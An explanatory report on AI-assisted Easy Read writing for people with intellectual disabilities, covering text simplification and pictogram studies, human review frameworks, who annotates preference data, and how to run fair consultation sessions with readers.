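Three master's students in language studies then assessed the two best models, Mistral-7B and mBARThez, reading 20 texts from the books and 10 political texts for each model. They answered 28 yes-or-no questions from the European guidelines about the choice of information, sentences and words, and gave 8 ratings for qualities such as fluency and coherence. Mistral-7B did better on most points for the books, but mBARThez had the higher overall rating for the political texts. Ledoyen and colleagues conclude that Mistral-7B was fitted too closely to the stories.

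The students' agreement score averaged 0.07, barely above chance. Such scores can be low when nearly all the answers are the same, so the students may have disagreed less than the figure suggests, but their ratings are still a weak basis for ranking two models. On the political texts, mBARThez also had better automatic scores. No reader with an intellectual disability assessed the output. Ledoyen and colleagues suggest that training assessors better, especially with disabled users, might raise agreement.

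It is also unclear how much fine-tuning adds to good instructions. Fernández and Díaz tested Mistral-7B with and without fine-tuning on the CLEARS Easy Read articles. Fine-tuning improved similarity slightly, but the readability index was 82.1 with it and 82.7 without it. They trained for at most three passes through the data, and longer training might have helped. An organisation with a few hundred good rewrites could start by including some as examples in its instructions and keeping the rest for testing. Fine-tuning would be worth paying for only if it did better on that test set.

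### Repeated automatic correction

Vicomtech's system tries to improve a finished draft. The model receives the original, the draft, a list of guidelines and five sample rewrites. It criticizes the draft and then writes a corrected version. A program calculates the new version's readability index and its closeness in meaning to the original, and keeps that version only if the average of the two has gone up. The cycle runs five times.

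Some of the first drafts came from a model that Calleja and colleagues had trained with DPO, which learns from preference pairs. In each pair, the researchers recorded APSA's version as the preferred text and the model's own draft as the rejected one, although nobody had chosen between them.

On the team's development articles, correction raised the average readability index of one set of Easy Read drafts from 64.3 to 74.3, while their similarity in meaning to APSA's versions fell slightly, from 0.880 to 0.869. APSA's versions averaged 60.3 on the index. The corrected drafts therefore scored as much easier to read than the expert texts the program was supposed to imitate, which is a reason to doubt the index.

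The examples that Calleja and colleagues print give good reason for suspicion. One article announces a swimming championship from 29 June to 3 July. The first draft gives both dates correctly, but the corrected version says "29 to 3 July". Another article announces a family concert. The first draft gives the venue but omits the starting time, while the corrected version gives the starting time but omits the venue. The corrected version also ends with a list explaining "orchestra", "multi-instrumentalist" and "narrator", although it doesn't use these words anywhere else.

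APSA's version of the concert notice leaves out the start time too, so a program could match it perfectly and readers still wouldn't know when to arrive.

These losses follow from how the system works. It gives a whole article a single score for closeness in meaning, so one missing month or venue probably changes the score very little. It then averages that score with readability, so a gain in readability can make up for a loss of meaning. The instructions may also have contributed, because Vicomtech's correction guidelines for plain language include a rule against removing important information, but its list for Easy Read does not.

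A better model would make fewer mistakes, but the program would still keep a misleading version if its average score was higher. A safer design would reject any version that had lost a date, place, amount or condition, whatever its score. A simple program can compare dates and amounts, but conditions are harder to check because a draft can contain all the right words and still lose the connection between them.

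Vicomtech's output was scored only with formulas. Calleja and colleagues say assessment by experts or the intended readers would be best but is expensive.

### Pictures

Easy Read also needs pictures, but general image models tend to produce too much detail and to change style from one picture to the next. In *Steering Generative Models for Accessibility*, Dickenmann, Merzouki and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 on three public sets of pictograms and icons. The largest, ARASAAC, has 11,972 pictograms for people who communicate with pictures. The images were often labelled with a single word, so the researchers had another model describe each one. For example, it described a picture labelled "friends" as three people standing with their arms around each other. Users of the trained model type a description and can specify the colours of the background,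 skin and hair.

There is no formal definition of a good Easy Read picture, so the researchers created a score from 0 to 1. It is higher for pictures with few colours, little fine detail, one main object, strong contrast, even outlines and a centred subject. On 275 images from 55 descriptions, the average rose from 0.40 before training to 0.47 after. A separate score for how well each picture matched its description also rose, from 24.3 to 31.2.

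The Easy Read score measures how tidy a picture is, so a neat drawing of a syringe would score well on a page about a blood pressure check, where it could frighten someone away. Ordinary photographs even scored higher than the pictograms on one of its six parts, the test for a single main object. The 55 descriptions were also easy to illustrate, with scenes such as a dog catching a frisbee or a person folding laundry. Writers of official documents more often need a picture for "consent" or "appeal", where the hard part is deciding what to draw.

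The trained model kept a consistent style, which helps readers who rely on familiar pictures, but it lost faces and other details when a scene had several people. Dickenmann and colleagues suggest generating four versions and choosing one, so whoever produces the document decides which picture to use. No person with an intellectual disability judged the pictures, and the researchers leave user studies to future work.

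### Human checkpoints

*A Human-in/on-the-Loop Framework for Accessible Text Generation* (Moreno and Martínez, 2026) proposes a way to decide when a person should step in. People "in the loop" guide the writing, for instance by accepting or rejecting a simpler word, while experts "on the loop" review finished texts selected using automatic scores. Under one sample rule, experts review a text if its readability index is above 80 but its BERTScore is below 0.85, because it may have lost meaning as it became easier to read. Their corrections are then used to revise the instructions or train the model further.

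The system may not approve high-risk content, such as medicine doses and legal warnings, without a person. Experts also check 5–10% of all other texts, including those that passed automatically. This sample helps an organisation notice that a model is getting worse, but it does little to protect individual readers. If 10 of 1,000 approved letters contain a serious mistake, a 5% sample has only about a 40% chance of including any of them.

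The review checklist is weaker. A text complies if it satisfies two-thirds of the checklist's six headings, so it could fail the one on keeping essential information and still comply. The CLEARS average has the same problem, because good marks elsewhere can make up for a missing fact. An organisation that adopts the framework should make the heading on essential information compulsory.

The framework's reviewers are experts, but people with intellectual disabilities contributed to the evidence behind it. In an earlier study, 25 of them and 25 older adults marked difficult words and judged possible replacements. Those with intellectual disabilities rejected every replacement offered for a word 7.6% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the older adults. Moreno and Martínez suggest that people with intellectual disabilities may be more flexible, though they may also have been more inclined to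 agree.

In the one worked example, a Spanish text says that hunting requires certain *trámites*, or official procedures. The model replaces the word with *papeleos*, an informal word for paperwork, and the review changes it to *trámites administrativos*, "administrative procedures". The approved phrase has the right official tone, but it is longer than the original and keeps the difficult word without explaining it. Nobody in the example asks a reader which version is clearer. Moreno and Martínez report no trial of the whole workflow, so it is not known how many errors it would catch or how much time it would take.

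### A lost condition and how to find it

Suppose that a council writes to people who use a day centre:

> You may continue to receive free transport to the day centre only if you return the enclosed form by 14 March. If illness prevents you from completing the form, please telephone us before that date and we will extend the deadline.

A model that has instructions to use short sentences with one idea each might produce this draft:

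> You can keep your free transport to the day centre.
> Send us the form by 14 March.
> If you are ill, phone us before 14 March.
> We will give you more time.

The rewrite still mentions the transport, the form, the date and the exception for illness, and its Flesch-Kincaid grade has fallen from 9.4 to 1.2. But its first line now reads as an unconditional promise of transport, so someone who finds forms difficult could reasonably decide not to fill this one in.

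To find the problem, an editor marks every word in the original that sets a condition or limit, such as "if", "only", "unless" and "before". For each condition or limit, the editor looks for the line in the draft that tells readers what happens if they do not meet it.

| Condition in the original | What the draft tells the reader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transport continues only if the reader returns the form by 14 March | To send the form, but not that the transport depends on it | Missing |
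| A reader who is too ill to complete the form can have more time | That people who are ill get more time | Kept |
| The reader must phone before 14 March | To phone before 14 March | Kept |

The editor restores the missing condition and makes the line about illness more exact:

> You get free transport to the day centre.
> You must send us the form by 14 March.
> If you do not send the form, your free transport will stop.
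> If you are too ill to fill in the form, phone us before 14 March.
> We will give you more time.

The editor should then trace each line of the new text back to the council's letter. "Your free transport will stop" follows from "only if", but the letter doesn't say when. A reader who has missed the deadline will want to know whether the bus is still coming on Monday, so the editor has to ask the council.

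## Whose preferences a model learns when few annotators have intellectual disabilities

Preference training lets readers set the standard for a good text, because choosing between two versions of a letter is much easier than writing one. But the model learns the preferences of whoever chose, and outsiders can rarely find out who that was.

*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI companies set their models' values, notes that Google's reports on Gemini mention considering gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity in some data work. The reports do not explain how the company screens annotators. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), many preference judgments come from a very small pool of people, sometimes the developer's own staff. A volunteer pool isn't necessarily more typical. In one dataset from more than 13,000 volunteers,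 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26.

Two newer projects recruited annotators more carefully, but neither used disability as a category. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, describe a Meta dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries, with subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and United Kingdom by location, age, ethnicity and politics to compare chatbots.

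### How readers drop out before they can vote

Many annotators come from crowd-work platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do short tasks for pay. Researchers decide who can see a task, and they often filter by education. *The Shape of Power* (2026), a study of power in film dialogue, required annotators to have a bachelor's degree and complete a two-hour training session and two qualification tasks. Very few people with intellectual disabilities could meet those requirements.

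Researchers sometimes apply such filters even when recruiting disabled people. For *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) recruited 110 disabled people through Prolific to mark language that demeans disabled people. One of their seven surveys was for people with an "intellectual or learning disability", yet all 110 participants had at least a bachelor's degree. Prolific's category combines two very different groups, and most people in that survey probably had dyslexia or a similar condition rather than an intellectual disability. Participants also had to pass attention checks and write short explanations in an "objective and educational tone". These requirements may suit a study of how to explain prejudice, but in a study of hospital letters they would exclude the people who most need easier letters.

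Qualification tests can also exclude or change the preferences a study needs to collect. *MENLO* (2025), a project on how natural AI answers sound in 47 languages, tested annotators against answers that the researchers had written and retrained anyone who scored below 80%. This makes sense when there is a right answer. But when annotators are asked which of two letters they find easier, such a test removes or retrains the people who disagree with the researchers.

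Paying per task penalises slow workers. Hara and Bigham (2017), in *Introducing People with ASD to Crowd Work*, spent about six weeks with three autistic men who also had intellectual disabilities. One man needed over an hour, and a researcher's help, to find and finish two tasks on Mechanical Turk. When all three copied details from the same receipt and business card, they took 2.6, 10.8 and 19.9 minutes. At a fixed price per task, the fastest would earn more than seven times as much per hour as the slowest. Annotators for Meta's dataset were paid hourly, which avoided this problem, but their rate depended partly on education, so people with less schooling could earn less for the same work.

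Slow or rejected work can also affect which jobs a person is offered next. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an assessment of how language researchers report on their annotators, cites a 95% acceptance rate on previous jobs as a typical screening requirement. At that rate, a worker with 100 completed tasks can have at most five rejections. In *Accessible Crowdwork?* (2015), Zyskowski, Morris and colleagues found that the design of crowd work can exclude disabled people and may damage their reputation scores.

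Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *Understanding the Microtask Crowdsourcing Experience for Workers with Disabilities*, surveyed 1,097 Mechanical Turk workers, of whom 181 reported a disability. Of those 181, 40% often had trouble finishing tasks in time and 38% often needed another person's help. Only 51 reported "learning difficulties", a broader category than intellectual disability. The survey reached only people who had managed to join the platform, so it probably understates the barriers.

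Quality checks can then discard the answers of people who get in. One of the men in Hara and Bigham's study correctly said that a picture showed soccer, but selected "yes" when asked on screen whether it showed baseball. An attention check would have rejected him although he understood the picture. Petrova and colleagues used a language model to flag low-effort messages, including single-word replies, and removed participants after three warnings. This affected less than 1.6% of their sample, but anyone who normally communicates in single words would be among the first removed.

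*A Labeling Task Design for Supporting Algorithmic Needs* (You, Park and colleagues, 2022) studied a South Korean government project that hired people from varied backgrounds to label objects in videos, choosing from 1,763 categories. One employer, whose workers included people with developmental disabilities, held 39 of the project's 114 login accounts. The researchers excluded all of its data because these workers had trouble marking objects and choosing six labels on their own. They did not interview these workers either, citing the pandemic and the workers' difficulty concentrating in remote interviews. The study's conclusions about how to help diverse workers take part therefore came from the workers who had found the labeling easier.

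AI companies have their own reasons to leave disabled people out. In *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), a data scientist describes dropping speech recordings that nobody could understand, although a colleague thought they probably came from people with speech disabilities. Company staff also named extra cost, time, and legal and privacy reviews as barriers. Getting consent from a reader with an intellectual disability takes more work, so a team with a deadline will be tempted to recruit someone else. The consent form may be harder to read than the texts the person is supposed to judge, and a guardian may also have to agree.

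### Whether other disabled people can stand in

People with other disabilities are often easier to recruit, but their judgments may not match those of readers with intellectual disabilities. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a Microsoft project, asked four people to judge whether AI answers were harmful to disabled people. Their listed experience covers mobility disabilities, neurodiversity, mental health conditions and low vision, but not intellectual disability. Two of them judged each of 525 answers. Their agreement score (Cohen's kappa) averaged 0.31, and was only 0.09 for answers that might express pity. Each annotator also gave the highest ratings to the kinds of harm closest to their own disability. If that pattern is general, a blind annotator will probably miss some of what matters to a reader with an intellectual disability.

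A fifth rater, who had no lived experience of disability, settled the 143 disagreements, calling 57 of the answers harmful. Kim and colleagues report that this rater flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the harm. This is only weak evidence for the value of lived experience, because it concerns one person. Most answers in the study were rated safe, so a disabled annotator might also have called fewer than half of the disputed ones harmful.

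There is less evidence on simplified text. In the Spanish study of difficult words described earlier, older adults were less easily satisfied than people with intellectual disabilities, so their judgments would have been a poor substitute.

### How a pooled vote hides a small group

Suppose a developer has two versions of a benefits letter. Version A explains every difficult word, and version B is more compact. If 90% of readers with intellectual disabilities and 30% of other annotators prefer A, and readers make up a share *r* of the pool, then:

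votes for A = 0.9 × r + 0.3 × (1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.6 × r

| Readers' share of the pool | Votes for A | Version the model learns to prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0% | B |
| 1% | 30.6% | B |
| 10% | 36.0% | B |
| One third | 50.0% | Neither |
| 50% | 60.0% | A |

A wins a majority only when readers are more than a third of the pool. If they are 1% of it, roughly their share of the population, a pool of 1,000 people contains ten readers, who raise A's expected total from 300 votes to 306. Chance alone would typically move that total by about 14, so nobody could tell from the result that the readers had taken part. A representative sample would not solve the problem, because readers would still be a small minority.

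The usual test would not reveal it either, because a model that always chose B would agree with 69.4% of all votes but with only 10% of readers. The developer would have to record which votes came from readers and report their results separately.

Petrova and colleagues ranked models separately by age group and found large differences. One model, Magistral Medium, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among British people aged 55 and over, a difference that a single overall ranking would not have shown.

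A model can learn to write differently for different requests, so the general public's preferences about travel advice need not affect how it writes Easy Read. The risk arises when annotators from the general public also judge the Easy Read, because they can read both of the versions they are comparing without difficulty and may well choose the one that sounds more professional.

### What each remedy costs and who gains control

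| Remedy | Main cost | Who gains control |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model or setting for the audience | Enough readers' choices to train and test it | Whoever defines the audience |
| Giving readers' votes more weight | Less reliable results | The developer, who sets the weights |
| Reserving places for readers | Recruitment, support and fair pay | Whoever sets the number and picks the people |
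| Principles written by a readers' panel | Time to draft and revise them | The panel at first, then whoever applies them |
| A readers' veto on named matters | Delays and rewriting | The panel, but only on the matters listed |
| Personal adjustment | Each reader's time, and protection of their data | The reader, if the settings are easy to see and change |

Reweighting is cheap because it needs no new annotators. But adjusting the pool to match the census, as Petrova and colleagues did, would leave readers with intellectual disabilities with about 1% of the vote. To outvote the others in the example, each of these readers' votes would have to count about 50 times as much as anyone else's. Ten people would then decide the result, and a mistaken click by one of them would count as 50 votes. The 1,000 votes would be about as reliable as 85 unweighted ones, by the standard formula for weighted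 samples.

Reserving places for readers with intellectual disabilities brings in more of them, instead of giving extra weight to the votes of a few. The size of the quota still matters, because a quota of 30% would give A only 48% of the vote. If these readers' choices are meant to decide how Easy Read is written, it is simpler to train a separate setting on their votes alone, in which case A wins with 90%. A German project has collected readers' choices for this kind of training.

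Readers also need options that differ in meaningful ways because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, people cannot express a preference for something that none of the options offers. They trained models towards particular values, such as traditional or secular ones, using an AI judge to pick the better answers. When the candidate answers came from ordinary sampling, the trained models beat the original only about half the time. When the researchers instead asked one model for four deliberately different answers, the trained models won about 70–90% of the time. The experiment tested values, not readability, but the same problem would arise if readers had to choose between two versions of a letter that both had long sentences. The developer should ask for versions that differ in length, explanations and amount of detail.

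Some developers may try to avoid recruiting annotators with intellectual disabilities by telling a model to judge as a member of the group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested this approach on three English tasks, using demographic labels that did not include disability. The labels improved results for the groups whose judgments the models already matched best and worsened them for the rest.

Written principles let a few readers influence many decisions, but someone has to interpret those principles. In *CommunityBench* (2026), three hired annotators used a written profile of an online community to judge which answer suited it better. They were told to set aside their own views, so the profile's writer had more influence than the community's members. A readers' panel could lose control in the same way if a developer turned "explain hard words" into a list of words the developer considered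 hard. The panel should therefore approve the final instructions and see examples of how the model applies them.

A veto is stronger but covers fewer decisions. Kim and colleagues gave disabled contributors an effective veto over their list of harms by leaving out any category these contributors did not find meaningful. For Easy Read, a panel could have a veto over childish pictures or the words used for disability. The panel would also need a quick way to get blocked texts rewritten, because otherwise a veto would delay readers' letters.

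The best starting point for Easy Read is probably a separate setting trained and tested on the choices of readers with intellectual disabilities, who would also have a veto on matters that should not be decided by majority vote. Reweighting is the weakest remedy when the pool contains only a handful of these readers, and it can make a dataset look inclusive without adding any more of them.

### A group model or a personal one

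A group model can repeat the pooling problem on a smaller scale. Fluent readers are probably a slight majority of people with intellectual disabilities, so they can outvote those who need audio or pictures when votes are pooled. The winning version may seem childish to someone who reads well and be useless to someone who doesn't read.

Adjusting a model to each person can deal with these differences, but it may require the system to know private things about them. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization*, Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025) warn that methods based on user profiles may raise ethical issues, and regard preference data as much easier to anonymise. That is true of a bare record that someone chose A, but less so of data from a small panel whose members also explain their choices. Kim and colleagues did not release their labels, to protect the annotators'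 privacy, so outsiders cannot check the disagreements.

People can also use software to guess at a disability that someone has never disclosed. *Introducing people with autism to inclusive digital work using microtask fingerprinting*, in ERCIM News, describes predicting workers' traits from their key presses and clicks to give autistic people suitable tasks. That purpose is helpful, but a council could use the same method to flag residents who seem to struggle with its letters, and if the list leaked, a fraudster could use it to find targets.

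It is safer to ask people what they want from the text, without using their diagnosis. The group setting determines the first version, and anyone can then ask for pictures, audio, more explanation or more detail. These choices can be stored on the person's own device, where the person can change or delete them.

Letting readers choose a few settings themselves is more practical than learning each person's taste from comparisons. The median annotator in Meta's dataset made 67 comparisons, and a reader who needed help with each one might take weeks to make that many. Some people will need help with even simple settings, and if a carer chooses for them, the result may reflect what the carer finds easy to read aloud.

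## Running sessions with readers

Even a panel made up entirely of readers can give misleading results, because its members may misunderstand the question or say what they think the organiser wants to hear. Gao and colleagues write that people with intellectual disabilities usually join research on text simplification only at the final evaluation, if at all, and that developers seldom use their comments to improve the system. In their own project, Gao and colleagues asked 15 readers to choose one from each pair of German texts that models had simplified, then trained the models further on those choices.

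### Recruiting beyond the most fluent readers

Organisers tend to recruit wherever they already have contacts. *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues, 2024) tested texts on tablets with 18 people aged 18 to 32 from an educational programme in Austria. All but one used a touchscreen every day, and 12 read simplified texts at least monthly. Most knew the style of simplified German used in the study, so they may have preferred some texts because they looked familiar. The group was suited to judging a news app for young adults, but it could not represent a 60-year-old care home resident who listens to letters.

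In *Successful interviews with people with intellectual disability*, Hollomotz used day centres and advocacy services in the north of England to reach a wider range of ages, interviewing 29 people between 22 and 68. All of them could speak, however, and Hollomotz accepts that interviews exclude the people who find it hardest to express themselves.

An organiser can reserve some places for fluent readers, some for slow readers and some for people who listen or rely on pictures. Everyone then judges the text in the form they would normally use. *Introducing ADLib* (Noret, 2026) describes a free library of research tools from the University of York that can be used with people who speak little or not at all. A participant can attach a "like", "dislike" or "not sure" card to a picture, or answer by pointing at images on a board. The boards so far cover school and future goals, so a hospital would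 have to make its own. It would also need to ask a follow-up question, because someone who puts "dislike" on a picture of a syringe may dislike the drawing or injections themselves.

### Consent and the right to stop

Before each of Gao and colleagues' sessions, a coordinator read the consent form and instructions aloud in simplified language and demonstrated the task with examples. Researchers and self-advocates have given 38 research terms a symbol and a plain-language definition each, and organisers can use these to explain words such as "research" or "consent" (Global Symbols, *Introducing a participatory action research set of symbols*, 2024).

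People may agree to one use of their answers and refuse another. Five of the 36 people in Säuberli and colleagues' study, which also had a comparison group without disabilities, did not want the researchers to publish their anonymised raw data. The researchers analysed those answers but left them out of the public files. A consent form for training a model should therefore ask separately about taking part, making recordings, training the model and sharing the data. It should also give a date after which people can no longer withdraw consent, because deleting someone's answers from a file does not remove their effect from a model already trained on them.

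To check consent, the organiser can ask people to explain or show what they would do if they wanted to stop. "Do you understand?" is a poor test because it is so easy to say yes. A red card on the table gives people a way to stop without having to say so.

Some people will not use the card, so the facilitator also has to watch for signs that they want to stop, even when a guardian has signed the consent form. One man in Hollomotz's study had been answering in short sentences. When the questions turned to sex, he moved to the far corner of his seat, fidgeted and gave one-word answers, and Hollomotz ended the interview.

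### Pay and support

Gao and colleagues paid all their readers 10 euros an hour, so slow readers did not lose money. In the project's final evaluation, readers judged an average of 60 pairs an hour and experts in text simplification judged 180. Pay should also cover practice and breaks, and people who stop early should get the full amount so that stopping does not cost them money. Earnings can reduce disability benefits in some countries, so the organiser should check whether this applies before anyone agrees to take part.

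Many readers will want a supporter with them. In a Swiss study, *Adults with intellectual disabilities’ satisfaction regarding their hospitalization*, having a caregiver present made it easier for people to complete a questionnaire. The researchers also thought that some participants had probably given socially acceptable answers. A supporter can make such answers more likely, particularly if the text is about the service that employs the supporter.

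The reader should choose their supporter and be able to ask them to leave. The supporter can work the tablet, read the text aloud exactly as written and notice when the reader is tired, but should not reword a question, suggest an answer or react to one. The facilitator notes any help beyond this so that the developer can later check whether the answers given with that help differ from the rest.

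Supporters can sometimes explain an answer that the facilitator cannot follow. One woman told Hollomotz that staff had stopped her from seeing her friends at the pub. With her permission, a staff member explained the background, but Hollomotz still reported the woman's view of what had happened.

### Session length and practice

Most of Hollomotz's interviews took place in two parts of 30 to 60 minutes, usually a week apart. Hollomotz generally typed up the first part before the second, which gave a chance to clear up misunderstandings. Säuberli and colleagues spread their work over three days, with four texts a day, and offered a break after each text. They tested at most five readers at a time so that help was available and nobody waited long for slower readers, while the comparison group was tested with up to 12 people at a time.

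Preference sessions can be more tiring than they look, because at 60 pairs an hour a reader has to read two texts and choose between them every minute. An organiser could start with 20-minute sessions and lengthen later ones only if readers want to continue.

Säuberli and colleagues tested their app with three people from the same programme, then piloted the whole study with three others. None of the six took part in the main study. They also put a practice round before each memory and reaction test, let people repeat it, and left the practice results out of the analysis. A preference session could begin with a pair of texts in which one is obviously easier and a pair in which both are identical. If a reader chooses one of the identical texts, the facilitator should explain the "no difference" button again rather than dismiss the reader.

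### Why people say yes

Some people agree with a question whatever it asks, which researchers call acquiescence. In the classic study, *When in Doubt Say Yes* (1981), Sigelman and colleagues found that people with intellectual disabilities often said yes in interviews both to a question and to its opposite. They concluded that answers to yes-or-no questions were likely to be invalid. They also described recency, a tendency to choose the last option on a list.

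Rapley and Antaki (1996), in *A conversation analysis of the acquiescence of people with learning disabilities*, studied interviews turn by turn and argued that what looked like acquiescence came from interviews that worked like tests. This challenged the view, held by many researchers, that acquiescence is a trait of people with intellectual disabilities. *Questioning the answer*, a later paper on conversations with young people with intellectual disabilities, explains the wider criticism that results may depend as much on how someone asks a question as on who answers it.

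In one of Hollomotz's pilot interviews, a man said that staff chose his clothes every morning. Hollomotz asked, "Are you happy with that?" and he said he was quite happy. Asked whether he would rather pick his own clothes, he said he would. He may have been agreeing with everything, but he may also have missed the words "with that" and thought he was being asked whether he was happy in general. Another man said he did not know what a character in a story should do. Hollomotz then suggested two opposite actions, and he agreed with each in turn. Hollomotz concluded that the interviewer should perhaps have accepted "don't know" the first time.

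These are readings of a few conversations, so they cannot show how often the interviewer is to blame. *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement*, a review of how to measure the quality of disability services, cites research in which more demanding questions brought more biased answers. That supports the critics, but the same question is more demanding for some people than for others. The setting and the person probably both matter, and an organiser can only change the setting. Excluding everyone who says yes too often would remove people who might have answered well if asked a better question.

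### Questions that make a yes less likely to mislead

Asking a question and its reverse shows how often readers say yes to both. Suppose 16 of 20 readers say yes to "Is this letter easy?" and 10 of the same 20 later say yes to "Is this letter hard?" At least six must have said yes to both. If exactly six did, then 10 of the other 14 found the letter easy, which is 71% instead of the 80% the first question suggested. The six who said yes to both still need another way to answer.

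The reversed question should use a word such as "hard" rather than "not easy". Hollomotz asked "Do you hate broccoli?" instead of "Do you not like broccoli?", although it felt strange. People often take a repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong, so the facilitator should leave a gap between the two questions and explain at the start that everyone gets some questions twice.

Either-or questions don't invite a yes, but people may still favor the option they heard last. The facilitator can therefore ask "Is A easier, or B?" and later "Is B easier, or A?"

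| First answer | Second answer | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | The reader finds A easier |
| B | B | The reader finds B easier |
| B | A | The reader chose the last option both times |
| A | B | The reader chose the first option both times |

A reader who guesses will choose the same text twice half the time, so one repeated pair is weak evidence of whether a particular reader is guessing. If both texts appear on screen together, they should also swap sides the second time.

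Pictures reduce the amount people have to remember. Hollomotz used 36 picture cards for 23 groups of questions. Some people barely noticed them, while one woman worked through them by pointing and saying what she liked and disliked. Answers can go on cards too. *Effect of Indoor Climbing on Occupational Self-Efficacy and Employability*, a trial with people with intellectual disabilities, used printed cards for "Yes", "Somewhat" and "No", which researchers showed to participants and explained before the interviews. They used only three answers because finer scales require more abstract thinking.

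Asking people to retell a text in their own words gives better evidence of understanding than asking if it was clear. A reader who says "I have to ring them" shows that they know what to do next, which a yes would not show. People who speak little can point to a picture of the next step or act it out. These checks would take too long to do for every pair at 60 pairs an hour, but the facilitator could do them for two or three pairs in each session. Hollomotz generally discarded a yes or no answer unless something supported it, such as an explanation or keen nodding, but kept the rest of the interview.

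Readers also need a way not to choose. In Gao and colleagues' app, each text had a button that said "I understand this text better", but they describe no button for "no difference". If a reader understood neither text, the app would still record one as the winner. Separate buttons for "I understand both the same", "I do not understand either" and "I don't know" would distinguish these cases. DPO, the training method in this project, requires a winner and a loser, so the developer could not use these answers as ordinary preference pairs. The developer should still count them, because a high number of "neither" answers means the drafts need to improve before anyone collects more choices.

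### A bad question and its repair

Imagine that someone from a hospital holds up its new letter and asks a reader:

> You didn't find this one too difficult, did you?

The negative wording makes "yes" ambiguous, "did you?" invites agreement, and "too" leaves open how much difficulty would be acceptable. The person asking also works for the hospital that wrote the letter. A better approach would be to put the old and new letters side by side, without saying which is which, and say:

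> We are testing the letters. We are not testing you.
> Which letter is easier for you?
> Show me a part that is hard.
> What does the letter tell you to do?

Readers can answer using cards on the table, with one for each letter and others for "the same", "neither" and "I don't know". The third line presents difficulty as normal, which makes it easier to admit. But a reader who wants to help might invent a problem, so the facilitator should ask what makes that part hard and accept "nothing is hard" as an answer.

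Hollomotz and *A person-centered approach* identify other kinds of question that cause trouble. The examples here apply their advice to a hospital letter.

| Question | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| How often do you get letters like this? | It asks about frequency | Did you get a hospital letter after your last birthday? |
| Is the letter clear and friendly? | It asks two things at once | Which letter is easier? Then, separately: Which letter is friendlier? |
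| How accessible is the layout? | It is abstract | Show me where you would look for the date. |
| What would other patients think of it? | It asks the reader to guess at other people's thoughts | What do you think of it? |

Before the sessions begin, an organiser can ask people with intellectual disabilities to check the questions for anything readers may find difficult or offensive. The Institute on Community Integration has a committee of self-advocates that reviews research questions in this way, according to the institute's *From the Editors*.

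### Trust and ASAN's review groups

Better wording will not help someone who has a good reason to hide confusion. In *Learning How to Write in Plain Language from Self-advocates*, Gross explains why, drawing on the experience of ASAN, which pays people with intellectual disabilities to edit its texts. Admitting confusion embarrasses most people, but it can have much worse consequences for these editors. Others may use their difficulty with money or politics as grounds to take away their right to vote or put them under a guardianship they do not want. It is therefore safer for them to say that a voting guide makes sense, even when it confuses them.

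In *We Aren't There Yet*, the self-advocate Weintraub describes the same embarrassment in meetings about disability policy. Weintraub asks what the difficult words mean, and afterwards people say thank you because they were too nervous or scared to ask. An organiser who measured confusion in such a meeting by counting questions would have greatly underestimated it.

ASAN's first group, ten editors, met in Vermont in August 2019 to work on an Easy Read guide to voting. They met over several days in short sessions with plenty of breaks. A chart showed each line beside its picture, and the group read every section together. The facilitators repeatedly asked whether the text made sense, whether the picture helped, whether the ideas were in the right order, whether there was too much or too little information, and what the editors would change.

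The question "Does this make sense to you?" encourages people to say yes, and ASAN learned mostly from what they said next. The guide introduced a list of candidates and then added, "This is called a ballot." The editors asked what a ballot was, so ASAN changed the line to "A ballot is a list of candidates you can vote for." The editors also wanted the word list at the front so they could learn the words before they needed them.

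Some of the pictures failed too. ASAN had used a hiker on a steep trail to mean "difficult", but the editors saw only someone hiking. A shield was supposed to mean "protect", but it made them think of the police, and their feelings about the police were more complicated. A writer could have followed every published rule on pictures and still made both mistakes.

Gross does not report testing whether later readers understood the revised guide better. The account is still good evidence that the group felt able to speak, because people who only wanted to please would hardly have objected to so much. Gross advises leaving extra time for editors to tell their own stories, even when these lead to no edits, because people who are often unheard want to be listened to. An organiser can also build trust by keeping anyone who assesses the readers' abilities or benefits out of the room, and by promising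 not to pass on what the readers found hard.

### Checking, shaping and rejecting

"We involved people with learning disabilities" can describe very different amounts of influence.

| Role | What readers can change | What to ask the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Words and pictures in a finished text | What did you change after they checked it? |
| Shaping | The topic, the order and how much to include | What did you decide only after they joined? |
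| Rejecting | Whether anyone publishes the text or uses the model | What happened the last time they said no? |

MacIntyre's *Easy read is a way of sharing information* is an example of checking. Advisers with a learning disability or autism check whether the charity's information is easy to read, and the document has a note saying they checked and signed it. IC Works' *Why Co-Production Matters in Easy Read* compares this kind of role to a final proofread. IC Works sells a service in which people with lived experience discuss drafts line by line, so it has a commercial reason to criticise simpler checks, but the distinction is fair. Even in its workshops, discussion starts from a draft, whereas the 15 self-advocates who advised Hollomotz joined earlier and helped decide what the interviews would cover.

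The Association of University Centers on Disabilities shows Weintraub the draft of the plain-language section of its policy newsletter, and Weintraub can approve it, reject it, or discuss which words people need to know. ASAN's editors had similar power over single words. They hated "special" because it reminded them of "special needs", and insisted on replacing it, so "special machines" became "counting machines". They let ASAN keep "special election" after the facilitators explained that it was the usual term.

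Gao and colleagues' readers chose between paired texts, and their choices changed a model, which a proofreader's corrections rarely do. But 13 people with backgrounds in computational linguistics had already chosen the two texts in each pair, and the app did not show readers the original. So readers could influence the model's style but could not point out that both texts left out something they needed to know.

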